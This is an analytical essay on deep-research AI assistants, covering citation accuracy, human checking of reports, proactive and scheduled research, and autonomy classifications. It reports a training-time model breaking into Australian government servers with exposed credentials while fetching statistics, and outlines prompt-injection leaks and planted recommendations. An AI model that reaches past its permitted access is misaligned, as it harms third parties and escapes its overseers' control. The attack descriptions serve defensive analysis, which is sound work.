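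The task, however, was an ordinary research question. OpenAI says such questions reflect what users might ask, and that it uses them to train models to find and analyse public information. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it kept going by other means. If OpenAI graded it mainly on its answers, as it had graded deep research in 2025, training may have rewarded persistence without teaching the model where to stop. That explanation is a guess, but the incident shows that a request for a statistic can lead to a break-in without anyone intending one.

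OpenAI's review also identified activity at other Australian agencies, and some of it is harder to classify. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the model made requests that returned configuration data and logs, using credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to every visitor's browser. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key to a health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. Someone could describe all of this as reading, since the agents requested data from servers and received it.

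OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model in training interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The alarm had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That shortened the delay from weeks to days but didn't prevent the hack.

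### What "read-only" guarantees

Read-only tools are worth having because they rule out mistakes like Operator's wrong food order and misdirected email. But they can still have side effects, depending on what the system reads and which servers it contacts.

Each request to a server is an action that can have side effects. It can leak data, as in ShadowLeak, and the server's software determines what happens next. Usually the server sends back a page, but the Medicare server carried out commands because of a flaw. Even an ordinary search by an assistant investigating a possible takeover for a company reveals to the search engine, and perhaps to the other firm's website, that someone is interested.

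A leak is also harder to undo than many of the actions in the earlier table for ChatGPT agent. People can change a leaked password, but they can't change a medical diagnosis, and they can change a home address only by moving. Whether a read-only run is reversible therefore depends a good deal on how private its material is.

Defenders of read-only systems can reasonably reply that these failures came from systems with more access than research requires, and that limits on addresses, logins and private data would have prevented the worst of them. The table roughly estimates what each limit would do.

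| Limit | Leak from a mailbox | Break-in through a public page | Planted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only addresses supplied by the user or a search engine | Stops most leaks | Probably stops it | No effect |
| No logins or connected accounts | Stops it | No effect, since the Medicare portal required no login | No effect |
| Keep private data and the open web in separate runs | Stops it | No effect | No effect |

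With all three limits, an assistant would have almost nothing to leak and few ways to misuse a server, which restores most of the guarantee. The address limit still lets some information out, because choosing one of *n* permitted addresses can convey up to log₂ *n* bits to whoever runs the site. But this matters much less if the assistant has no private data.

The limits have to work in practice, though, and ShadowLeak shows that a developer's description of them isn't enough to establish that they do. The limits also make assistants less useful to the many users who want to compare their own documents with what is on the web. OpenAI and Google have both connected their products to email and file storage to meet that demand.

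Planted recommendations remain possible under all three limits, since the system only has to read a public page and rely on it. Restricting searches to trusted sites helps if the user knows which sites to trust. A simpler way to protect private material is to limit a run to the user's own email or files, as Gemini allows. This excludes outside sources from that report but also removes the web access that Radware's attack relied on.

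## Whether people can check the reports

A report with a planted recommendation or an ordinary mistake looks much like an accurate one, so readers find these errors only by checking. Much of the case for calling deep-research assistants augmentation tools rests on a person reading the report and deciding what to do with it. This protects against errors only if readers can find them and actually look for them.

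### Good reports and accurate reports

Readers first notice a report's clarity, thoroughness and organisation, which are a poor guide to whether it is right.

In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial products, mostly in August and September 2025. An AI judge scored the reports' quality. A separate fact-checking agent picked out statements about things such as numbers, dates and events, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown, even if the report cited no source for it.

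Claude came second of nine for quality but second to last for accuracy, with 61% of its statements right. Manus, a general-purpose agent, was second to last for quality and first for accuracy, with 82%. Gemini did well on both. (The quality judge was itself a Gemini model, but a GPT-5 judge produced nearly the same ranking.)

DeepResearch Bench, the most widely used test in this area, scores report quality and citations separately. Du, Xu and colleagues published it in 2025 with 100 doctoral-level research tasks. The quality score compares a report with a reference report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. Both scores look at the finished report, so they can miss errors made during the research.

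Yu and colleagues looked for such errors by running all 100 tasks through two open-source research frameworks and having GPT-5 examine the full record of each run. They found no error in 44 runs of the framework that used GPT-5 and in 13 runs of the one that used a model called Step-3.5-Flash. The frameworks' scores on the benchmark's citation measure were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.41.

The frameworks also failed differently. In 51 runs the first strayed from the instructions, and in 80 the second made claims that its evidence didn't support. GPT-5's judgments may have favoured the framework it powered, and neither framework is a commercial product. Still, two systems with similar citation scores can need different kinds of checking.

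### How often the citations hold up

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, split each answer into statements and filled in two tables. In the first, *Cᵢⱼ* is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise. In the second, *Fᵢⱼ* is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Then

citation accuracy = Σ *CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ* / Σ *Cᵢⱼ*

citation thoroughness = Σ *CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ* / Σ *Fᵢⱼ*

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and its sources could have supported ten correct citations. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A product can raise its accuracy by including citations only where they are most likely to be correct and leaving the other claims without a source.

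They put 303 questions to nine search and research products in August 2025. In December, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, had 11 systems write articles on 100 subjects that already had a new, expert-reviewed Wikipedia article. The three audits give quite different figures for the same companies' products:

| Product | DeepTRACE: citations that the source supports | Wiki Live Challenge: statements that the cited source supports | DeepResearchEval: statements that are right |
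|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini | 50% | 42% (2.5 Pro), 67% (3 Pro) | 77% (2.5 Pro) |
| Perplexity | 58% | 28% | 59% |

Some of the difference in scores comes from the counting rules. DeepTRACE left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that wouldn't open, whereas paywalls and statements without a nearby citation may have lowered the scores in Wiki Live Challenge. DeepTRACE also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. I wouldn't use any of these numbers to choose between products. But DeepTRACE and Wiki Live Challenge, the two audits in this report's table that tested citations, both suggest that readers should expect many bad citations.

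Readers who check only that a link opens a relevant page will miss most errors and will often be wrongly reassured. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models a search tool and tested their citations. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 81% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

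An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. In Wiki Live Challenge, cited sources contradicted only 3% to 7% of statements. In DeepResearchEval, an average OpenAI report had 46 checkable statements, of which fewer than 3 were wrong and about 8 remained unsettled. In *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark, the judge therefore records separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

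*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how true claims end up with the wrong citations. The researchers traced errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In two of the systems, agents that summarised one document at a time rarely made errors. Errors were much more common when an agent combined several documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the lead agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were made-up claims, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as naming only one source for a sentence that draws on two.

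The cited page doesn't confirm such a claim, so the reader still has to find out whether another source does.

More searching may leave more of a report's claims unsupported by its sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Their scoring may have contributed to the measured decline, because it assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which would penalise longer passages. But if even half of the decline is real, the reports from the longest runs are the ones that most need checking.

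All these audits used models older than the ones in the newest products of late 2026, which may well do better.

### What no citation check can find

A reader could open every source, confirm every sentence and still be misled by what the report leaves out.

Wiki Live Challenge gives the best measure of how much the reports leave out. Wang, Xu and colleagues broke each Wikipedia article into separate facts and looked for each one in the AI-written version. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 31% of them. On an article about parasitic ants, every system gave the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts.

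The 31% figure may understate how useful the reports are, because a useful report doesn't have to contain everything in an encyclopedia article, and the scoring ignored statements that cited the original Wikipedia page. The systems were told not to read that page, but about a third of the statements in Perplexity's articles cited it anyway. Still, the missing specialist details are ones a newcomer to the subject wouldn't think to ask about.

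A report can also omit one side of an argument. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either statements in favour or statements against. Between 55% and 95% of each deep-research product's answers were one-sided. OpenAI's product had the most accurate citations but was still one-sided more than half the time. A user who phrases a question with a conclusion in mind may get a well-sourced report that agrees with it.

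Sometimes the system retrieves contrary evidence and leaves it out of the report. Yu and colleagues found that their two frameworks overlooked conflicts between sources, or relied too heavily on one source, in 10 of 100 runs for one and 23 of 100 for the other. A reader who checks the report's citations won't notice the omission, because the contrary page isn't cited.

### How long checking takes

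Suppose a report makes 100 cited claims and 10 are wrong. A reader who checks 10 at random has about a 33% chance of finding none of the errors. In general, with *N* claims of which *k* are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is

*P*(none found) = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. At three minutes a claim, checking all 100 would take five hours. The table shows how far a smaller sample gets.

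| Wrong claims out of 100 | Chance that 10 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 78 | 3 hours 54 minutes |
| 10 | 33% | 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 23 | 6% | 11 | 33 minutes |
| 40 | 0.4% | 6 | 18 minutes |

The third row corresponds to the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test. At that error rate, half an hour of spot checks will very probably show that a report has problems. Spot checks become less likely to find errors as assistants improve. With two errors left in 100 claims, the reader has to check most of the report to have a good chance of finding either one. Readers of a very accurate report will also find fewer errors, so they will be reminded less often why they are checking.

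Finding one error also doesn't correct the others. If 10 of a report's 100 claims are wrong, a reader who checks 10 claims at random will find one error on average and miss the other nine.

Checking a claim may take longer than three minutes. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people investigated claims in data-driven articles using purpose-built software. They reached an average of 6 verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading and choosing what to check. At that pace, 100 claims would take nearly seven hours.

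Reports vary in length, but OpenAI's averaged 142 statements in the DeepTRACE audit. At three minutes per statement, checking one report would take about seven hours. OpenAI claimed that its polymer report saved the researcher four hours. A full check of a long report could easily take more time than the assistant saved.

A sensible reader checks the claims on which the decision depends rather than a random sample. If a company's choice of supplier comes down to five facts, checking them takes 15 minutes. I think this is the best answer to the arithmetic above, but it assumes that the reader can tell which facts matter and that the report includes all of them.

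### What readers actually do

None of the studies below gave people deep-research reports, so they can only suggest how readers of those reports behave.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether people open the sources. Its participants used AI chat systems that cite references. On every system, they hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Someone preparing a decision from a long report has more reason to click than someone asking a chatbot a question, but also has many more links to check.

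Professionals aren't necessarily more careful. In *GhostCite*'s (2026) survey of researchers, 13 of 75 AI users said they cite papers it suggests without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that self-reports like these don't measure how often invalid references get through. People may also understate habits that embarrass them.

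Two older experiments tested whether people notice when an AI is wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a conventional search engine or one based on a language model. On routine questions, people using the language model worked faster and were about as accurate. When the model gave wrong information, though, they tended to rely on it.

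*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar study of 758 management consultants. On a business problem chosen because AI handled it badly, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The task was typical of their work, and the AI made their judgement worse. By the definition used here, that isn't augmentation, even though a person made every final decision.

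Both experiments used short tasks and models from 2022 or 2023. Today's assistants make fewer of the mistakes those models made, but that doesn't show whether people have become better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report from the consulting firm Deloitte. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for it.

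According to the Associated Press in October 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a colleague with a book that doesn't exist. He found up to 20 errors. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to repay part of its fee, but maintained that the report's substance and recommendations were unaffected.

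The corrected version disclosed the use of tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the department ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These tools weren't a deep-research product, and Deloitte didn't publicly say that AI had caused the errors. The case is still relevant because Deloitte and the department both had the report before the public did, and neither caught a quotation that anyone could have checked against the judgment.

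Rudge didn't need a random sample because he recognised the colleague's name, knew her field and found the title preposterous. An expert can catch errors in seconds that a lay reader would miss even after an hour, so the quality of human review depends heavily on who does it. People often ask for a research report because they don't know the subject, which makes them less able to check it.

### Remedies

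One remedy is to show the supporting passage next to each claim. A reader might then check a claim in 30 seconds (a guess) rather than three minutes, and 100 claims would take 50 minutes. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a step towards this by marking claims for which it retrieved no evidence as "LLM memory", according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Readers can then check those claims first.

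Providing evidence for each claim also helps the system itself. Hirsch and colleagues gave the agent that writes the report raw excerpts from sources instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use uncited information. This simple change brought a small improvement: the share of claims that the citations supported rose by 5%, with no loss of quality. The results for readers were more encouraging. When Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the parts of an answer in which the model had less confidence, people spotted wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions.

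Search logs can show which pages the system read and then ignored. Yu and colleagues needed such logs to find neglected contradictions, but developers don't routinely release them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Neither study tested whether logs help ordinary readers. A person who doesn't have time to check the citations probably won't read a record of 60 searches, so logs are likely to be more useful to auditors and other software.

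A second system can do some of the checking. As an invented example, suppose a checker flags 80% of wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones. In a report with 10 wrong claims out of 100, it flags 8 wrong claims and 9 correct ones. At three minutes each, the reader checks these 17 claims in 51 minutes and catches 8 of the 10 errors. Spending the same time on a random sample would catch one or two.

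Existing automated tools may be good enough to check the reports. In DeepResearchEval, the fact-checking agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. Another expert, helped by GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 disagreements and judged the agent right in 70% of them. That suggests the human experts had misjudged about 14 of the 80 statements, although the AI assistance may have biased the review towards the agent. Hirsch and colleagues' automated judge matched human labels 76% of the time, and the two human annotators didn't always agree with each other.

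But those figures cover only statements in the report, so a checker of this kind won't detect omissions. It also moves part of the review from a person to a machine, which is fine if the aim is fewer errors but weakens the claim that a human reviews the result.

### Advice or a delegated decision

One view is that a report is only advice. The assistant doesn't spend money or sign contracts by writing it, and the reader can reject it. People have long acted on research they didn't verify, as when a minister relies on a briefing without checking the footnotes or a manager trusts an analyst's summary. If that doesn't make the analyst the decision-maker, it shouldn't make the software one either.

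The opposing view is that when people don't have time to check a report, they have in effect delegated the decision to the assistant, even if a person is formally responsible for it. If checking takes longer than the research would have, readers will skip it. They will then usually follow the report's recommendations, because although they are free to reject them, they have no grounds for doing so.

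The comparison with the analyst is fair only up to a point. A manager trusts an analyst because of a track record, and can ask why a source is missing or hold the analyst responsible. Deep-research products have a track record too, but in the audits above, a large share of their citations didn't support the claims attached to them. Responsibility also stays with the firm that uses the software, as it did when Deloitte repaid the money.

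I think the two sides disagree mainly because they have different readers in mind. The first view fits a chemist who knows the literature, wants a few leads and will read the three papers that matter before planning an experiment. The second fits an official who has a day to form an opinion on an unfamiliar subject and adopts the report's conclusion.

We can often tell the cases apart by asking what would have happened if the report had reached the opposite conclusion with citations that looked just as respectable. The chemist would probably have noticed something odd, but if the official would have signed that version just as readily, the report determined the decision.

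## Research started by a schedule or read by other software

Even the official who signs whatever the report recommends has asked a question and received an answer. In other arrangements, the assistant searches, reads and writes in the same way, but either nobody types a question or the report goes straight to another program.

### Pulse and the question nobody typed

Users of an ordinary deep-research assistant learn only what they think to ask about. OpenAI described this as a burden on the user in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). It launched Pulse for Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. Each night, without being asked, ChatGPT chose a few topics and researched them, and in the morning it delivered short cards, such as an idea for a quick dinner or the next step in training for a triathlon.

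According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, ChatGPT chose topics based on stored memories and past chats, reactions to earlier cards, direct requests, current news, and Gmail and Google Calendar for users who connected them. Memory had to be on, while the two apps were off by default. OpenAI also wanted some "discovery", so ChatGPT could research subjects that the user had never raised but that were close to their interests.

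Users could request a topic, and OpenAI aimed to include it the next morning if they asked before 10 p.m. They could also rate a card, ask a follow-up question or switch Pulse off. A screenshot in the launch post shows ChatGPT listing the next day's planned topics and asking what else the user would like. This resembles Gemini's plan review, except that Pulse apparently does the research even if the user doesn't reply.

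In an ordinary run, the user writes the question *q*. With Pulse, the question for night *t* was roughly

*q*ₜ = *g*(*I*, *H*ₜ)

where *I* is whatever the user has asked for, *H*ₜ is the chats, emails, ratings and news available that night, and *g* is the model's choice of topic. Other people write part of *H*ₜ. Someone who emailed the user could therefore influence what the system investigated, whereas a planted web page in an ordinary run can only influence how it pursues a question the user chose. (This follows from the design and isn't a reported incident.)

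Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes Pulse as both a more proactive AI and "a new feed to scroll". A feed that adapts to ratings may drift towards what people enjoy reading, which isn't always what they need to know. OpenAI tried to avoid scrolling by giving users a limited set of cards each morning.

OpenAI began retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks on 17 June 2026, about nine months after its launch (Engadget, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026). OpenAI said it had learned that proactive features work best when users can steer them. This matches the experience of students who tested Pulse before launch, many of whom began to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as cost.

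### Scheduled tasks and standing instructions

Scheduled tasks are older than Pulse. In the first version, which Fortune (2025) described in January of that year, a user could ask once for an overview of the day's financial news, for example, and ChatGPT would write a new one each day when the market closed.

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task in the late-2026 version can also watch for a change, use information from its previous runs, or start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Tasks that respond to such events can run up to 720 times a day across a user's account. Reading 720 results at two minutes each would take 24 hours. Few people will come near the limit, but OpenAI clearly didn't base it on how much a person can read. A task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, in which case it pauses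 until the user responds.

Running time is harder to interpret when a schedule starts the research. Each run may take only minutes, but months can pass between the user's last instruction and the latest run.

One reply is that a standing instruction is still a human goal, whether someone writes it once or types it every morning. People leave standing orders with stockbrokers and librarians, and nobody thinks this puts the stockbroker or librarian in charge.

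For a narrow instruction, this is right. OpenAI's example is asking ChatGPT to report when a package arrives. The question stays the same every hour, whatever else is in the mailbox, and the task ends when the package arrives. In the notation above, *q*ₜ depends almost entirely on *I*.

OpenAI's suggested replacement for Pulse is a vague instruction that asks ChatGPT to go through old chats and emails each day and pick out whatever might interest the user. The user now writes the instruction, but ChatGPT chooses the topics much as it did before. One could test how much of the goal is the user's by giving the same instruction to accounts with different histories. The more the topics differ between accounts, the more the goal comes from the data and the model rather than the instruction.

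Instructions also become outdated. OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. The reply also doesn't cover tasks the user never wrote, such as the "Weekly finances update", whose subject and schedule OpenAI chose. According to OpenAI, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT can create this task, which users can pause or delete once they notice it.

OpenAI's dots, agents that keep working between conversations, go further. OpenAI says users give a dot a goal and connect the apps it needs. Since late October, some dots can also text their users unprompted. If the goal is something like "keep my conference on track", then for weeks the dot will be choosing what to look into.

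### Reports that go to a program

With Google's version of deep research for developers, a program submits the question and collects the report, so a person may never read it. In Google's sample code, the program checks every ten seconds whether the report is ready. Developers can switch on plan review, but a program could approve every plan by sending the sample message, "Plan looks good!", without anyone reading the plan.

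Google lets developers specify a fixed set of fields for the report, instead of prose, so that "downstream applications" can process the results. Suppose a company's purchasing program requests a report on each potential supplier, with a field that rates risk as low, medium or high. If two sources disagree about whether a supplier pays its taxes, the program may receive only the word "medium". A person reading the full report could have looked into the dispute, but the program can't unless its developer included a field for it.

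Mistakes are also harder to reverse when a program reads the report. A report has no effect until a person or program relies on it, and a program may do so within seconds. If that program can reject a supplier, the combined system has write access even though the research agent is read-only.

Google's own examples are less extreme. It says financial firms use the agent for early due diligence, the background checks before a deal, and describes it as helping investment teams. That suggests people still read the results, though Google is describing a product it sells.

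### The DeepSurvey experiment

In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes literature surveys mainly for AI readers, with a coding agent as the reader. The system reads papers in full, compares them in groups, and examines published code for details that the papers omit.

The coding agent had to improve a type of neural network that learns to solve physics equations. It worked on four problems (one in fluid flow, two in heat and one in waves) for up to eight hours, without internet access. Depending on the condition, it received a DeepSurvey survey, a survey from a rival system called SurveyForge, a highly cited survey written by people, or no literature. The researchers ran each condition three times and reported the best run.

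They measured the relative error

*e* = ‖*û* − *u*‖ / ‖*u*‖

where *u* is the correct solution and *û* is the network's. An error of 0.015 is roughly 1.5%. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Literature supplied | Average error, all four problems | Wave problem | Average error, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.017 |
| Survey written by people | 0.065 | 0.163 | 0.032 |
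| SurveyForge survey | 0.163 | 0.510 | 0.047 |
| DeepSurvey survey | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The agent given DeepSurvey's survey did best by a wide margin and was the only one to beat the published benchmark of 0.038. But nearly all of its advantage over the agent with no survey came from the wave problem. On the other three problems, the agent with no survey did about as well, and the agents with the other surveys did worse.

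The wave result is also odd because the survey barely covered waves. The agent searched it for "wave equation" and related terms, found only two passing mentions, and then devised its own method. Yang and colleagues argue that the survey had given the agent a deep enough understanding to do this. They may be right, but they ran each condition only three times and reported only the best run, so luck is hard to rule out.

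On average, citations supported 63% of the claims in DeepSurvey's surveys, the best score of the systems compared. The coding agent could succeed even if parts of the survey were unreliable, because it could try an idea, measure the error and drop whatever failed. The purchasing program has no such test, so it would accept a false claim about a supplier.

An early trial also shows that a goal set by people can leave an agent room to choose subgoals they didn't intend. Yang and colleagues had asked only for the best score. The agent with DeepSurvey's survey found that some of the equations have direct mathematical solutions and solved those without training a network. The researchers excluded the run and changed the rules because they wanted to study networks that learn.

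### Research agents inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model. These claims and the figures below are self-reported.

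By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. At that ratio, agents worked about 25 hours for each eight-hour human day, so even staff who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

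Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The rest, a sizeable share, needed no intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, and the intervention figure counts a correction that saved the project the same as a quick answer to a question.

OpenAI also reports that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is only weak support for the company's claim about priorities, because a one-sentence decision about what to study can require thousands of lines of code.

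The label matters more for OpenAI's intern than for a chemist's literature assistant because the intern helps build the next AI model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published his own post at the same time, warning of the dangers of faster AI progress and calling on companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Two papers the original authors rejected

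In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom than OpenAI's definition allows. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on each. It had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, extra computing power for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference.

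People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the literature reviews, the part of the work closest to what a deep-research assistant does.

They rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. On one paper, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed direction in the remaining 100 or so hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats rather than rethinking the research. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

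Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models have come out since.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's. A well-defined task comes with a standard for success, and the agents in the case studies did well on the parts that had one. They struggled to judge whether an idea deserved another week of work, a decision OpenAI says it leaves to people.

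The case studies also contain some evidence that software can catch some factual errors when it reads another program's report. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case the researchers found. It was much worse at deciding whether the research was worth doing.

### Where "assistant" stops being a fair word

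The underlying loop is much the same in all of these arrangements. The table shows how they differ on the four criteria from an ordinary run that someone requests and reads.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Running time | Undoing the effects | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | ChatGPT picks topics, the user steers | One session a night | Little to undo | The user, next morning |
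| Scheduled task | The user, once, or sometimes OpenAI | Repeats, perhaps for months | Depends on app permissions | The user, if they read it |
| Google's agent inside a program | A developer or the program | Usually minutes | Depends on what the program does next | Possibly nobody |
| Coding agent with a survey | Experimenters | Up to eight hours | Confined to an isolated workspace | Automatic tests, then experimenters |
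| OpenAI's research intern | Researchers | Often hours | Depends on its tools | Researchers, with limited time |

A system can still fairly be called an assistant when no person starts its research. Someone who leaves a useful article on a colleague's desk is helping, even if the colleague didn't ask for it, because the colleague can throw it away. Pulse helped in the same way as long as it only produced cards. The word also fits the research intern while a researcher judges its results, though it fits less well as the researcher has less time for each one.

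When other software reads the reports, whether the system is still an assistant depends on what that software does before a person sees them. If it only files the reports for an analyst, they still assist the analyst. If it acts on them first, nobody has had a chance to reject the advice, and calling the system an assistant wrongly implies that someone has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the "user" in their scheme to be software, which is fine for describing who is involved, but augmentation requires a person whose judgement improves.

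A single product can be both an augmentation tool and an autonomous agent. Suppose the purchasing program requests reports on 50 suppliers, rejects 40 and passes ten to a manager, who reads those ten reports carefully and picks a supplier. The system assisted the manager with those ten but rejected the other 40 on its own, and the manager has no reason to open the reports on them, even if one is wrong.

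## The 2025 AI Agent Index and other sorting rules

Anyone who compiles a list of AI agents has to decide what to do with products that assist people in some uses and act on their own in others. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) considered 95 products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and included 30. For each one, the Index records who makes it, what it can do and what its developer has published about its safety. Feng also devised the five levels of autonomy with McDonald and Zhang.

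### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues used deep-research assistants to help find candidates for the index. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, for the most significant agents on the market, specifying that they should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". To find products the assistants had missed, they compared the results with three existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. People made all the final decisions. This is a fair example of augmentation, though few readers of an assistant's report have three other lists to check it against.

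The researchers then applied three groups of criteria, as of 31 December 2025. A product had to pass four tests of agency and show one sign of impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose.

A product can be an agent and still be left out of the 2025 AI Agent Index. GitHub Copilot is missing because it only writes code. OpenAI's research intern would be ineligible however much it did on its own, because the public can't use it.

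Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, relying on public documents and running no experiments. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The Index's ratings therefore depend heavily on how companies describe their own products.

### The four agency tests

Staufer and colleagues combined earlier definitions of an agent into four tests, gave each a working threshold, and required a product to pass all of them. They didn't try to settle what an agent is. The last column below applies the thresholds to a deep-research mode that can only search and read. Its ratings are inferred, because the Index doesn't rate such a mode separately and the list of candidates has no entry for one.

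| Test | Working threshold | Read-only research mode |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least L2, where user and system plan and work together | Passes |
| Goal complexity | At least three tool calls without help, on a high-level task with no step-by-step instructions | Passes |
| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools | Fails |
| Generality | Copes with vague instructions and adapts to related new tasks | Probably passes |

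Deep-research assistants easily pass the first two tests. Anthropic's rules of thumb allow its research assistant 3 to 10 tool calls even to look up a simple fact.

The autonomy threshold is less exact than "L2" suggests. The researchers also describe it as the point where a system does most tasks independently but still needs a person for critical decisions. In the five-level scheme, an L2 user does much of the work, so this description sounds closer to L3 or L4. The difference doesn't affect deep-research assistants, which the Index places at L3 to L5.

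The 2025 AI Agent Index requires write access, which excludes read-only modes. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause harm directly. By that reasoning, a system that only writes reports belongs with the chatbots. They also distinguish browser agents from the web search in ChatGPT and Claude, which mainly retrieves and summarises information.

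OpenAI's deep research fails the test even though it could run Python from the start and so could technically write to a computer, for example by saving a graph. The test also calls for "substantial changes" to the environment, and a graph saved in an isolated workspace hardly counts.

A more serious problem is that a system can fail this test and still affect the outside world, as in the ShadowLeak attack. The test works well for finding systems that can book a flight or delete a file, but it would miss one that leaks a file while reading it.

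A product that only did research wouldn't qualify for the Index. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a research mode, but they are included because of their other tools. Even so, 12 of the 30 products in the Index advertise research and information synthesis, compared with 11 that advertise automating business workflows and 7 that advertise operating websites and apps.

Staufer and colleagues kept the same tests and cut-off date when they presented the Index at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. OpenAI has since also begun offering deep research inside ChatGPT Work, which can have write access. The same research request can go to a mode that fails the third test or to a product that passes it, depending on where in ChatGPT the user types it.

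### The autonomy levels in the Index

The Index rates chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini at L1 to L3, because they typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. It rates browser agents at L4 to L5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, works on its own once it has an instruction, and users can't easily steer it until it finishes.

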